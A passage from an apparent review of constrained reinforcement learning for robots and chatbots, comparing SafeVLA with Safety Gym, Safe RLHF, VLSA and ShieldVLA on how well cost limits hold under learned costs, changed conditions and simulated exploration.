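SafeVLA fills a gap between the other experiments:

| Starting policy | Exact cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Safety Gym: the multiplier nearly always kept cost close to the limit, but with a large loss of return | Li, Ruan and Geng: true cost exceeded the limit by roughly 20% to 35% on navigation tasks |
| Pretrained | SafeVLA: cost met the limit, and success was higher than without a constraint | Safe RLHF: few responses were harmful according to people, but the limit applied only to the learned score |

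A pretrained policy does not seem to make the multiplier less reliable, and it probably makes a useful result easier to reach. Unlike Doggo, SafeVLA's robot could already do some of its tasks when constrained training began. The gap between measured and true cost appears when the cost is learned. This supports the view that the learned cost, rather than pretraining, is the main obstacle to applying the robotics results to chatbots. But the evidence is indirect, because the four experiments also differ in their tasks, and none trained SafeVLA's network from scratch under the same constraint.

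Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the robot stayed safe when conditions changed. When lighting, colours and materials all changed at once, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 3.2. This is above the limit of 2.5 but only about a quarter of FLaRe's cost under normal conditions. Garbled instructions cut the success rate to 29.6% but raised the cost only to 2.5, so the robot mostly failed without causing damage. FLaRe's cost more than tripled when the instructions merely used synonyms.

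The SafeVLA paper gives weaker evidence that the robot learned to avoid new kinds of harm. GPT-4 suggested five more types of unsafe behaviour, such as colliding with walls or getting stuck in doorways, and SafeVLA's cost for these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original five definitions covered between 95% and 100% of the new violations, so training had already penalised nearly all of this behaviour.

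Zhang and colleagues also report that no SafeVLA episode had a cost above 10 in their analysis of rare, severe failures. That analysis is unlikely to cover the Fetch task, where the average cost was already 8.1. The constraint still limits only the average cost, and every violation counts equally, whether the robot nudges a cup or knocks down a knife. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting costs by severity and limiting the worst outcomes with CVaR.

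The largest gap for safe exploration is that all training and testing took place in a simulator. The multiplier started at 0.001, so the robot faced almost no penalty at first. If the average cost fell steadily from 13.5 to 2.5 per episode over the first million steps, and every episode lasted the full 600 steps, the robot would have caused about 13,000 unsafe events before it met the limit. In a simulator, these events waste only computing time, but a real household could not tolerate them.

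*VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA for a different reason. SafeVLA's training makes unsafe actions less likely, but nothing checks the robot's actions once it is in use. *VLSA* therefore adds a separate safety layer that enforces explicit limits on movement and requires no further training. Such a layer could also protect a robot while it learns, just as blocking a network connection protects other computers from a coding agent. But it can enforce only limits that someone has written down.

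*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps safety in the training but replaces the usual trade-off between reward and cost. A safety critic estimates from camera images whether the robot is in a region where it can stay safe. The robot is trained to maximise reward inside that region and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, its average cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The critic learns from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns using a written rubric, so developers do not have to label costs by hand. But those scores can be wrong, just as the learned cost used to train a chatbot can be.
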